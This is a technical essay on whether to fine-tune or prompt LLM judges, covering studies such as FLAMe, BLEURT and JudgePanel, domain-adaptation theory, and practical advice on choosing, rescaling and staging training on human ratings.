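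An experiment at Meta suggests that fine-tuning can make a large judge worse at a new task, even when humans labelled the training data. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B vision-language model on six sets of human-labelled images to answer a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it was unsafe. They then tested the judge on a different dataset, where it had to pick the safer of two images. F1 (averaged over the two classes) fell from 73.1 for the prompted model to 49.4, about what guessing would give. On single images like those in the training data, fine-tuning had raised F1 from 72.8 to 89.5.

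The judge had learned about image safety but could apply it only in the format it had practised. When Wu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for reaching the right verdict after writing out its reasoning, the score on pairs rose to 82.2. The score for matching images to text, the other skill they tested in pairs, rose much less, from 59.4 to 60.6. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can therefore produce a better or worse judge than prompting does, depending on the training method.

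### Large judges that did improve

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training AI agents to operate scientific software. The system uses a judge to decide from an agent's screenshots whether the agent finished its task. Sun and colleagues built the judge by fine-tuning a 72B vision-language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained it on 4,700 judgments written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, after discarding any that disagreed with a verified record of whether the task had succeeded.

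Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision on a benchmark of web agents from 64.5% to 73.5% but lowered its recall from 83.4% to 79.0%. On scientific software, which was further from the training data, precision rose only from 41.5% to 43.7% and recall stayed at 80.1%. F1 rose from about 72.7 to 76.2 on the web tasks and from 54.7 to 56.5 on the scientific ones. According to the paper's text, fine-tuning mainly improved recall, but its table shows the gains in precision.

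These gains are modest, and the conditions were unusually favourable. People would rarely disagree about whether an agent had set the date in an astronomy program, and the filter removed the teachers' mistakes, so the remaining difficulty was almost entirely input shift. Even so, repeated judging helped more than training did on the scientific software. When Sun and colleagues ran a 72B judge four times and accepted a task as done only if all four verdicts agreed, precision reached 58.6%, with recall at 75.3%.

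In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B on a far larger scale, using 2.5 million examples of judging collected from human annotations, model annotations and synthetic data. JudgeBench, in the table below, consists of hard pairs in which one answer is correct, and When2Call tests judgments about an AI system's use of software tools. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer with the answers shown in both orders, so guessing scores 25%.

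| Judge | JudgeBench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9% | 75.8% |

On JudgeBench, fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples helped less than switching to the larger model of the same family, and far less than switching to GPT-5. On tool use, the fine-tuned 20B judge beat both models. Xu and colleagues made much of their tool-use data by inserting errors into correct calls, which gave them many relevant examples with labels that were correct by construction. Few teams will have such data for their own task. FLAMe, an earlier judge trained on a large mixture of rating tasks, also improved on tasks kept out of its training.

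Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for human ratings in *JudgePanel*. They started with 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and tested on benchmarks that shared no questions or answers with it. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, their full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 72.3% to 87.5%. Qwen3-32B gained about as much, rising from 74.5% to 89.2%. The trained 14B judge beat the untrained 32B model by 13 percentage points.

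Training the 14B model on the votes alone raised its score only to 76.3%, so most of that gain came from the rest of the method. Qian and colleagues also had several strong models discuss each pair in writing. They kept the discussions that reached the same verdict as the human vote, trained the judge to produce such discussions, and then used reinforcement learning. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the trained 14B judge scored 91.3%, while prompting the panel of strong models directly scored 94.5%. This kind of training mostly produces a cheaper version of a judge that the team could already have prompted.

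### How strong the prompted alternative has become

Prompted judges have improved since most of these comparisons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared four of them with 14 decision models, which are trained to return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On JudgeBench, averaged over both orders of the two responses, the best decision model scored 84.6%. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% when it had to answer at once and 93.1% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning.

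One of Subramanian's controls compares the effects of specialised training and reasoning. Kev-4B, a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, scored 68.3% on JudgeBench when given a checklist of questions about each answer. The general Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% when it had to answer immediately and 84.0% when it could reason, so reasoning improved accuracy far more than specialised training did. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took about two minutes per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

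Reasoning matters less when a judge is measured against people's opinions. On HelpSteer2, six of the decision models correlated slightly better with human ratings of helpfulness than any prompted judge (0.45 to 0.50, against 0.43 to 0.44). The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that training helps, but stronger evidence that even the best prompted judges agree only moderately with people about helpfulness.

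Each prompted judge also has its own threshold for accepting an answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on questions with known answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the choice of model caused more of the variation than anything else. On the few items where nearly all the judges agreed, the most lenient model accepted every answer and three others accepted none. Replacing one prompted judge with another can therefore change a service's pass rate even when both are accurate overall.

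Open models are a usable option for teams that can't send their texts to an outside company. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a 14B open model with no training as a judge, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks, and that Qwen3-4B agreed 87.8% of the time. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on long conversations, recommends the open-weight gemma-4-31b as a cheap alternative to the leading commercial models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that several open models of 32B or more closely matched one annotator's labels on safety and correctness questions, but most models of 8B or less missed the study's threshold.

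Biskupski and Kleber found that Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned as a judge, gave unexpected results with any prompt except its developers' own, which is a problem for a team with its own rubric. They also had to drop three of OpenAI's models because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful or illegal. A team that needs a judge for harmful outputs may find that a commercial model's filters block them too.

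Almost all of this evidence is in English. In Zubiaga and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's correlation with human ratings was 0.08 lower on the Basque version of FLASK than on the English one, and prompted Llama 70B's was 0.11 lower. Even so, the best general model was still far more accurate in Basque than any model trained as a judge.

### A decision rule

The first step is to prompt the strongest judge that the team is allowed to use, which sets the baseline that any trained judge has to beat. The prompt should include the raters' full guideline if one exists, since in Janusko and colleagues' toxicity study the guideline alone produced most of the improvement that training did. Where answers can be right or wrong, the prompt should also include a reference answer. In Subramanian's tests, a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 brought 11 of the 14 decision models to between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench,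 about level with the reasoning judges. It is also sensible to run a second model from another developer and read the answers on which the two disagree. Few researchers combine several judges; only one of the 33 papers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* did so.

Cost justifies training a judge only at high volume. Subramanian paid about 8.3 cents to score 16 answers to one question using GPT-5.6 with reasoning. At that rate, the Basque team could judge 10,000 answers for around $52, much less than the cost of preparing data and training a model. A million answers a month would cost about $5,200, and a cheaper judge starts to make sense. Training is one way to get a cheaper judge, and another is to have GPT-5.6 write one reference answer and a ready-made decision model do the scoring, which cost half a cent for the same 16 answers.

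Another way is to let a cheap judge handle the easy items and send the rest to a stronger model. On LLMBar, a benchmark about following instructions, Subramanian sent Opus the 17% of items on which the cheap judge was least confident and matched the accuracy of using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, sending 41% still left accuracy about three points below that of Opus alone. Subramanian set the confidence threshold on labelled development data, so a team with no ratings would have to guess it.

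If privacy rules out commercial models, the baseline becomes the best open model the team can run on its own hardware. If that is a capable model with around 30B parameters or more, the team should keep prompting it unless the texts and rating rule behind its source ratings are clearly close to the target's. The large judges that improved with fine-tuning had labels checked against facts, millions of examples, or written reasoning from stronger models. Scores alone from another task offer none of these, and without target ratings the team wouldn't notice if training had made the judge worse.

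Training is most promising when the team can run only a small model, or when every available model is weak at the task. On FLASK, training improved Zubiaga and colleagues' 8B judge but made their 70B judge worse. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), an 8B vision-language judge improved by 14% on one multilingual benchmark after training on another. A judge for Basque should start from a model that already knows the language, even if all the ratings are in English. A small trained judge may still be worse than a large prompted one, as it was on FLASK, so training a small judge is an option for teams that can't use the large one.

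In either case, the team should keep the untrained model and score the same answers with both. If the trained judge gives far more top marks than the untrained model, as Latxa 70B did, the prompted version is safer to use until someone has rated a sample.

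## Choosing and preparing ratings from other tasks

Suppose the Basque team can run only a small model and decides to train it. The team has to choose among dozens of public collections of human ratings, none of them about question answering in Basque. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that helps with this choice, although it predates language models. The bound splits the error of a judge trained on other tasks into parts, only one of which shrinks as the team adds source ratings.

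### Why more source ratings may not help

The bound applies to yes-or-no judgments, such as whether to publish an answer, and to any judge $h$ from a fixed family of models. Leaving out a sampling term, which shrinks as the team collects more unrated texts, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')].$$

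The left side is the target error, the share of target texts on which the judge disagrees with the people it is meant to replace. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the corresponding share on the source task, and more source ratings usually reduce it.

The distance $d(S,T)$ depends only on the texts. Half of $d$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree with each other on source texts and how often they do on target texts. When $d$ is large, two models can agree on nearly all source texts but disagree on many target texts.

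The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of $h^*$, the best single model for both tasks. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the source is within $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ of their rate on the target. It is also at most the sum of their source error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

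The telephone help line from earlier illustrates $\lambda$. The source raters accept any correct answer, while the help line's staff accept only short, correct ones. Suppose both groups see the same answers, of which 40% are wrong, 30% are correct and short, and 30% are correct but long. The texts are identical, so the distance is 0. But any decision a model makes about a long correct answer will disagree with one of the two groups, so $\lambda$ is 0.30. The source errors in this table are invented.

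| Source ratings | Source error | Highest possible target error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A judge that disagrees with the source raters on only 1% of answers must disagree with the help line's staff on at least 29%. Training on more source data only makes the judge's errors on long answers more consistent.

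Estimating $\lambda$ requires ratings from the target task, as does estimating labelling shift in general. Ben-David and colleagues ignored $\lambda$ in their experiment on positive and negative product reviews because people largely agree about which reviews are positive. A team borrowing ratings of "helpfulness" has less reason to assume similar agreement.

The distance is easier, since unrated texts are enough for a rough estimate. Train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts, and let $e_S$ and $e_T$ be its error rates on the two sets. Then

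$$\hat d = 2\,(1 - e_S - e_T),$$

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. (This underestimates the $d$ in the bound, which is too hard to compute exactly.) When Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target, the sources that were easiest to tell apart from them led to the highest errors. For the Basque team, a classifier would separate English from Basque perfectly and give every English source the same useless score of 2. Translating everything into one language first would make the comparison more informative.

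### Four things to compare

The first thing to check is what the raters judged, because a mismatch with the target task raises $\lambda$ directly and more data won't remove it. If the Basque team cares about correctness, it should look for ratings of correctness and be wary of votes for the better chat reply, which also reward tone and length. It should also check how the labels were made, since a dataset's name can mislead. For example, one of the training criteria in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) is whether a reply reads as AI-generated. The replies come from HC3, a dataset that records whether a human or a model wrote each one, but the training label is a majority vote by five language models on how the reply reads.

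The next criterion is the form of the judgment, which can be a score, a class or a choice between two texts. In Meta's image-safety experiment, described earlier, a judge fine-tuned on single images did no better than guessing when it had to compare two. Form ranks below quality because a team can fix some mismatches in form, for example by turning scores into comparisons.

The third priority is similar texts. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) show how much the texts can matter when the question and the form of the answer stay the same. They ran eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had marked whether the cited evidence supports a sentence. One scorer was an entailment model, trained on human labels of whether one sentence follows from another, and was in effect a judge trained on a source task.

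On AttributedQA, which has short claims, the entailment model was the best of the eight scorers. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90. On LFQA, which has long answers, it fell to 0.53, while BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, reached 0.91. Answer length can't fully explain the drop, because the entailment model was again the best scorer on HAGRID, another long-form dataset. An entailment model trained on different data scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the poor result there doesn't apply to all entailment models.

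Raters are the last consideration only because a team can seldom choose them. In SummEval, experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries and barely agreed. Narayanan's analysis found that which system wrote the summary explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they rated. It explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, while the choice of news article explained 11–16%. A judge trained on the crowdworkers' ratings could therefore learn something about articles but almost nothing about which summarizer is better.

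Checking whether raters agree with one another, the usual test of rating quality, would not have revealed this, because both panels were internally consistent. Narayanan suggests measuring how much of the variation in the ratings lies between systems, which any team can do if the source dataset records which system wrote each text. A low share is a warning sign when the goal is to compare systems, though a high share doesn't prove that the ratings are right.

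It is also worth checking that the raters were people. Among well-known open judges, the Vicuna judge was trained on 20,000 human votes, but Auto-J and JudgeLM were trained on GPT-4's judgments.

### What earlier studies found about predicting a good source

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studied a version of this problem under the name intermediate-task training. They used the same two steps as TANDA and asked which sources helped. Their models are obsolete and few of their tasks involve judging, but they tried far more combinations than anyone has tried with judges.

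*Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) started this line of work. BERT scored 70.0 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, when trained only on RTE's 2,500 examples. Training first on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples of the same kind of question, raised the score to 83.4. Training first to spot sentences with swapped words, in a set of 600,000 where half had been altered, lowered it from 70.0 to 59.6. Training first on MNLI also lowered BERT's score on a different target, judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 54.0 to 44.0 when there were only 1,000 target examples.

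A source dataset's size was a poor guide to how much it would help in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, where Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tried 11 sources on each of 10 targets. Cosmos QA, with 26,000 questions about everyday causes and effects, raised target scores by 2.6 points on average, while QQP, with 364,000 pairs of questions to check for the same meaning, lowered them by 7.1. Similarity to a helpful source was not a reliable guide either, since SocialIQA, which also consists of commonsense questions, lowered scores by 7.9. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that the harmful sources made the model forget what it had learned in pretraining.

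Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tried to predict the best source in advance. Their simplest method, which needs no labels, runs each dataset's texts through BERT, averages the resulting vectors, and ranks sources by how close their average is to the target's. A more elaborate method, task embeddings, fine-tunes BERT on each task and records which weights matter most, so it needs target labels. The table shows the average rank each method gave the source that turned out to be best, across targets with up to 1,000 training examples. With 32 candidates, a random ranking would average 16.5.

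| Ranking method | Target labels needed? | Classification and scoring tasks | Question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of source dataset | No | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Similarity of texts | No | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Task embeddings | Yes | 8.2 | 4.0 |

Choosing a dataset by text similarity worked well for question answering, where many of the datasets come from Wikipedia. For classification and scoring, the group closest to judging, it was only a little better than picking the largest dataset. Using target labels hardly improved the results. *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings* (2021) describes how to predict a task's embedding from a list of its properties, without annotated examples, but a better embedding would help only to the extent that embeddings predict transfer.

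*What to Pre-Train on?* (Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of selection methods and tested 42 source tasks on 11 target tasks. Of the combinations, 53% raised the target score and 44% lowered it, by up to 60%. The target task most like judging was STS-B, in which people scored how similar two sentences are. Training on 1,000 of its examples gave a score of 87.35. The best source raised that to 89.93, but the average source lowered it to 86.31.

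Poth and colleagues also found that ranking sources by text embeddings worked better than briefly fine-tuning each candidate on the target, which takes far more compute. With their best methods, trying the top three sources and keeping the best one came within 1% of the best possible choice. The Basque team can rank sources this way, but it can't tell which of the top three is best without target ratings.

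All four studies also fine-tuned on target labels before measuring performance. They therefore show which sources prepare a model to learn the target, and those sources do not always produce a good judge without target labels. In the TANDA experiments, QNLI and ASNQ looked equally good as sources for TREC-QA until the adapt step, which fine-tunes the model on TREC-QA itself. I would therefore use this research mainly to rule sources out. A source labeled for a different question can seriously hurt performance however large it is, and text similarity is a reasonable way to choose among sources labeled for the right question.

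### FLAMe: using many sources at once

A team that can't identify the best source can train on many. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes FLAMe, a judge trained at Google on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks. A task here means one question about one dataset, so a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and correctness counts as at least two tasks.

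This has some theoretical support. Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to several sources and showed that a mixture can lie closer to the target than any of its parts. The support holds only if one model can still do well on both the mixture and the target.

The FLAMe team rewrote every dataset in one text format with three blocks: the instructions, the text to judge with its context, and the human rating, which the model learns to produce. In one example, the model must judge whether a news article supports everything in a summary. The article reports that a London council will sell a Henry Moore sculpture. The summary describes a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth", which the article doesn't mention, so the correct output is "No" with a short explanation.

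Preparing each dataset took three to four hours, including reading the dataset's original paper and asking its authors about anything unclear. The paper lists about 55 datasets, so preparing them all comes to roughly 200 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. The Basque team could prepare five well-chosen sources in half a week.

Training sampled each task in proportion to its number of examples, counting at most $2^{16}$ (65,536) per task. With this cap, a dataset of 500,000 ratings appears about 13 times as often as one with 5,000, instead of 100 times.

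FLAMe started from PaLM-2-24B, a model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training, along with scores for two variants discussed below. None of the benchmarks was in the training data.

| Benchmark | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (better of two replies) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact (is a claim supported?) | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
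| ContrSearch (text continuations) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| LitTrans (literary translations) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| LFQAEval (long answers) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| CoPoet (poems) | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Dipper (paraphrases) | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.3 |

Scores on the two largest benchmarks improved greatly, and FLAMe roughly matched GPT-4 on both. This is good evidence that broad training on human ratings can carry over to new datasets. The gains were largest where the training ratings measured nearly the same thing as the benchmark. For example, FLAMe's training data included more than a dozen datasets about factual support, which is what LLM-AggreFact tests.

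Some of FLAMe's gain on RewardBench may come from differences in answer length. Its reasoning score, which covers mathematics and code, rose from 45.2 to 94.7. But the FLAMe team found that the better answer was the longer one in only 6.5% of the mathematics comparisons, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would score over 90% on them. On "Chat Hard", a set of difficult chat comparisons, FLAMe improved only from 61.2 to 66.2.

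Scores on CoPoet and Dipper didn't improve at all. The Dipper result is surprising, because at least three of FLAMe's sources involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Noisy human ratings could be the cause, since even the best prompted model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 50.6 on Dipper. Apart from RewardBench, the scores come from at most 256 examples per task, so a change of three or four points on a single-task benchmark could easily be chance.

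Vu, Krishna and colleagues don't compare FLAMe with a judge trained on only the closest sources, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from breadth. They also used a single weak base model, which made improvement easier. A current model with the same number of parameters would have less room to improve and could get worse, as Zubiaga and colleagues' larger judge did.

### Testing each source, and why that took the target benchmark

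The FLAMe team also measured what each training task contributed. They trained a separate copy of a partly trained FLAMe on each task for 3,000 steps and looked at how the scores changed in each part of RewardBench. They gave a task 2 points for a clear and stable improvement, 1 for a slight one, 0 for no effect and −1 for harm.

The team used these points to weight the tasks in the new mixture. Generally useful tasks got a weight of 100,000, tasks that helped in one category got 30,000 for that category, and the rest got 3,000. A generally useful task that was also especially useful in two categories got 160,000. For the three weakest categories, the team raised the two most helpful tasks to 200,000. They chose these weights by intuition and did little tuning.

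Training PaLM-2-24B on this mixture produced FLAMe-Opt-RM, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench using about a twenty-fifth as many training examples as FLAMe. The search itself was expensive, though. Testing 102 tasks for 3,000 steps each takes 306,000 steps, ten times as many as FLAMe's full training run. (The team suggests using smaller models for the search.)

The greater problem for a team without ratings is that the search used RewardBench's own labels. Vu, Krishna and colleagues had looked for a substitute among their other held-out tasks but couldn't build a reliable one, because a model's score on those tasks was only weakly correlated with its score on RewardBench.

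Ding and colleagues had the same difficulty with ready-made scorers. They held out each dataset in turn, picked the scorer with the best average on the others, and compared it with the best scorer for the held-out dataset. The picked scorer's area under the curve was 0.172 lower on average. Using MiniCheck, a purpose-built fact checker, on every dataset would have reduced that gap to 0.044, but they could identify it as the safest choice only after seeing all the results.

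A good result on other rated tasks is therefore weak evidence that a source suits the Basque team's task. The team can still use held-out tasks to detect a source that makes the judge worse at everything.

A judge can change with little further training. FLAMe-RM is the finished FLAMe trained for 50 more steps on an equal mix of four sets of comparisons, covering general helpfulness, mathematics, code and safety. At eight examples a step, that is about 400 examples, all from datasets FLAMe had already trained on. The RewardBench score rose from 86.0 to 87.8, mostly because the score in the Chat Hard category rose from 66.2 to 75.7.

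The same 50 steps lowered the ContrSearch score from 69.9 to 57.5. That benchmark is small. Its scores are consistent with a set of 113 items, which would make the drop about 14 answers. Chance could explain much of this drop, but FLAMe-Opt-RM, the other variant tuned for RewardBench, scored even lower, at 48.7. A team that tested only on RewardBench would have judged both variants to be improvements.

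### Ratings from other languages

FLAMe's training data is mainly English, so its results don't answer the Basque team's question about language. The closest precedent is a machine translation paper, *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), in which Wang, Adelani and colleagues built a judge of translations for African languages that had almost no ratings. They started from AfroXLM-R, a multilingual model adapted to African languages, and trained it on ratings of translations between well-resourced languages. The resulting judge, AfriCOMET, had a Spearman correlation of 0.441 with new human ratings covering 13 African languages, better than earlier automatic measures.

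AfriCOMET's source ratings meet the criteria above well. The raters had scored the adequacy of translations, and the target task needed adequacy scores in the same form. The main difference was the language, which the base model already handled. This fits Zubiaga and colleagues' results in Basque, where starting from a Basque-proficient model mattered more than translating the training data. Still, 0.441 is a moderate correlation, so individual scores from such a judge should be used with caution.

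In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models, which are judges whose scores guide the training of another model, transfer across languages. They trained reward models on human preferences in one language and used them, unchanged, to improve summarization and dialogue models in other languages. People preferred the improved models to the originals in up to about 70% of comparisons. Sometimes a reward model trained in another language gave better results than one trained in the target language.

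This is encouraging, but it measures the models that the judges helped to train, not the judges' verdicts on single answers. The evidence for borrowing ratings from other languages is therefore fairly good if a team wants to improve a system, but weaker if it has to accept or reject each answer.

### Preparing the ratings

Sources rarely share a scale. The simplest remedy is to stretch one onto another. A score $y$ from 1 to 7 becomes a score from 1 to 5 with

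$$y' = 1 + 4\cdot\frac{y-1}{6},$$

so a 5 becomes 3.67. This lines up the ends of the scales but not what the raters meant by the points between them. If the first panel used 5 out of 7 for "acceptable" and another used 4 out of 5, the judge will learn two different scores for the same verdict. Before any of this, the team should check which end of each scale is good, since the direction sometimes differs, as it did for Janusko and colleagues' toxicity data.

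Turning scores into comparisons avoids most of the problem of some panels scoring more harshly than others. If the same raters gave two answers to one question a 4 and a 2, the training example records only that the first is better, so it doesn't matter whether that panel was harsh or generous. But a judge trained only on comparisons never learns how good an answer must be to be acceptable, so a team that needs a pass mark can't rely on comparisons alone.

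Merging scores into a few classes is a compromise. Ben-David and colleagues counted product reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded the three-star reviews, where the boundary was unclear. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* maps several datasets onto 0 and 1 and uses equal numbers of each label. Balancing the classes keeps a judge from learning to always give the most common label. But if most of the team's real answers are fine, a judge trained on an even split may reject too many of them, as AVA probably did after training on mostly incorrect answers.

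FLAMe's training data keeps each dataset's original scale and describes it in the instructions. Based on the bound, this seems the best option for a language model trained on several sources. If the judge reads only the answer, two rating rules can give the same input different correct outputs, so $\lambda$ has to be large. If the judge also reads the rubric, the inputs differ, and one model can follow both rules. This lowers $\lambda$ but raises the distance term, because the judge must now apply a rubric it has never seen.

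For that to work, the judge must be trained on varied rubrics. If every training example has the same rubric, the model can ignore it without doing worse in training. The Basque team should therefore combine several sources with different rules, and pair each source with the instructions its raters used. The FLAMe team followed the original annotators' instructions wherever they could find them. Pairing the target's rubric with ratings that people made under different rules would teach the judge to misread that rubric.

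Duplicates need attention because public datasets can contain the same examples. FLAMe's evaluation leaves out one part of RewardBench because three of the four datasets in that part were also in FLAMe's training data. Overlap can also occur within a dataset. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, the split between training and test data is by item, so the same prompt can appear in both with different answers. The held-out score then partly reflects training on the same prompts. It is safer to keep all answers to one question, or all summaries of one article, on the same side of the split.

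Careless deduplication can also delete valid data. In SummEval, the identifier belongs to the news article and repeats for each of the 16 systems, so a script that keeps one row per identifier reduces 1,600 summaries to 100. Narayanan also found one public copy with 1,700 rows and another with only an averaged score for each summary. Expert ratings can't be separated from crowdworker ratings in the averaged copy, so a team should look for the version with individual ratings.

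A team should check the licences for both the ratings and the texts that people rated. Vu, Krishna and colleagues used only datasets with permissive licences, and they avoided labels written by models such as GPT-4 partly because some providers forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models. One copy of SummEval has a permissive MIT licence but includes full news articles, and Narayanan points out that the licence can't grant rights to those articles. By August 2026, SummEval's original download location required a login, so it is sensible to keep a copy of any source the judge depends on and record its origin and terms.

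## Fine-tuning in stages: order, settings and a worked example

The Basque team has several sets of ratings, some closer to its task than others, and has to decide how to train on them. It has no target labels for TANDA's adapt step, but it can finish training on the source ratings that most resemble the target, such as human ratings of whether an answer is correct. Experiments with judges of machine translation suggest that this helps on average, but it can make a judge worse.

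### A procedure that needs no target ratings

A staged run for the Basque team could go like this:

1. Start from a model that already handles Basque, and keep an untouched copy for comparison.
2. Fix the learning rates, the number of passes and the stopping rule before training begins.
3. Train on the broad mixture of ratings, each with the instructions its raters used. This is the transfer step.
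4. Train on the nearest ratings, at a lower learning rate and for fewer steps, with some of the broad ratings mixed in. This stands in for the adapt step.
5. Save the model after each stage, because the last one may make it worse.

Researchers have made the last stage gentler by cutting either the number of steps or the learning rate. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) kept the learning rate at $10^{-5}$ and cut the number of steps from 800,000 to 40,000. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made two passes in each stage but cut the rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, the same twentyfold cut as in TANDA. Its second stage also used a different training method, which usually needs a lower rate. Rates like these suit training all of a model's weights, and low-rank adapters usually need higher ones.

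In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish text. A lower learning rate in the second stage preserved more of the English, but the number of steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the rate, and below a certain rate there was no further benefit. If a team lowers both the rate and the number of steps, its judge will therefore also learn less from the last stage. That seems a sensible trade for less forgetting when the last ratings come from a task that only resembles the target.

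The stopping rule is harder to get right. In *Tailoring Domain Adaptation for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, Shterionov and colleagues (2023) measured the loss on held-out data every 1,000 steps in the first stage and every 500 steps later, and stopped after five checks without improvement. Their held-out data in the first stage came entirely from the source, so the Basque team could copy the rule for that stage. For the last stage, the team would have to hold out some of its nearest source ratings because it has no target ratings.

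But a judge can keep improving on the source data while getting worse on the target task. In Zubiaga and colleagues' experiment, the 70B judge gave more top scores with each pass over the training data. Capping training at a low number of passes, such as one or two, limits this drift. The team can also keep one rated task out of training and return to an earlier saved version if the judge's agreement with the human ratings on that task falls.

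### BLEURT, from no target ratings to half of them

BLEURT is a judge that compares a text with a reference and predicts a human rating. It is outdated, since it builds on BERT, but Sellam and colleagues tested it on a new task after training on anywhere from none to about half of that task's ratings. Their experiment is a rare direct test of how much the earlier stages help on their own.

The first stage used no human ratings. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them automatically to make 6.5 million pairs, each with an original and an altered version. They masked some words and had BERT fill the gaps, translated passages into another language and back, and deleted words at random. BLEURT then learned to predict several automatic measurements of each pair, such as how many words the two versions share and whether one follows from the other.

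BLEURT's second stage of training used human ratings of translations, collected for WMT, an annual competition. The third stage used ratings from WebNLG, a competition in which systems turn structured facts about subjects such as buildings or artists into sentences. WebNLG has 4,677 rated pairs of a system's text and a reference, with separate ratings for meaning, grammar and fluency.

| Stages before WebNLG | Result on WebNLG |
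|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs, then translation ratings | About level with BERTScore, with no WebNLG ratings |
| Synthetic pairs only | Competitive with the baselines after training on as few as 836 rated pairs |
| Neither | Needed about a third of the data to beat the baselines on most tests |

Sellam and colleagues conclude that BLEURT gives acceptable results without any target ratings. That is fair, but after two stages and hundreds of thousands of training steps, BLEURT was only about as good on the new task as BERTScore, which needs no ratings at all and can be used straight away. BLEURT became the better metric once it had some WebNLG ratings to learn from. Without them, it also gave each text only one score, which had to be used for meaning, grammar and fluency alike.

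The synthetic stage mattered most when human ratings were scarce. On the 2017 translation test, with 5,360 ratings to train on, it raised BLEURT's average Kendall correlation with people from 0.598 to 0.625. On the 2019 test, with 147,691 ratings, the rise was from 0.332 to 0.338. (The 2019 ratings were also noisier, which could hide some of the benefit.)

The synthetic stage also helped when the training texts were worse than the texts being judged. This is often the case with public ratings, because systems improve after the ratings are collected. Sellam and colleagues simulated this gap by training mostly on low-rated translations and testing mostly on high-rated ones. Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a moderate imbalance, and at a stronger one it fell below BLEU, a simple count of matching word sequences. With the synthetic stage, it fell below them only at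 the most extreme setting, which left 12% of the training ratings.

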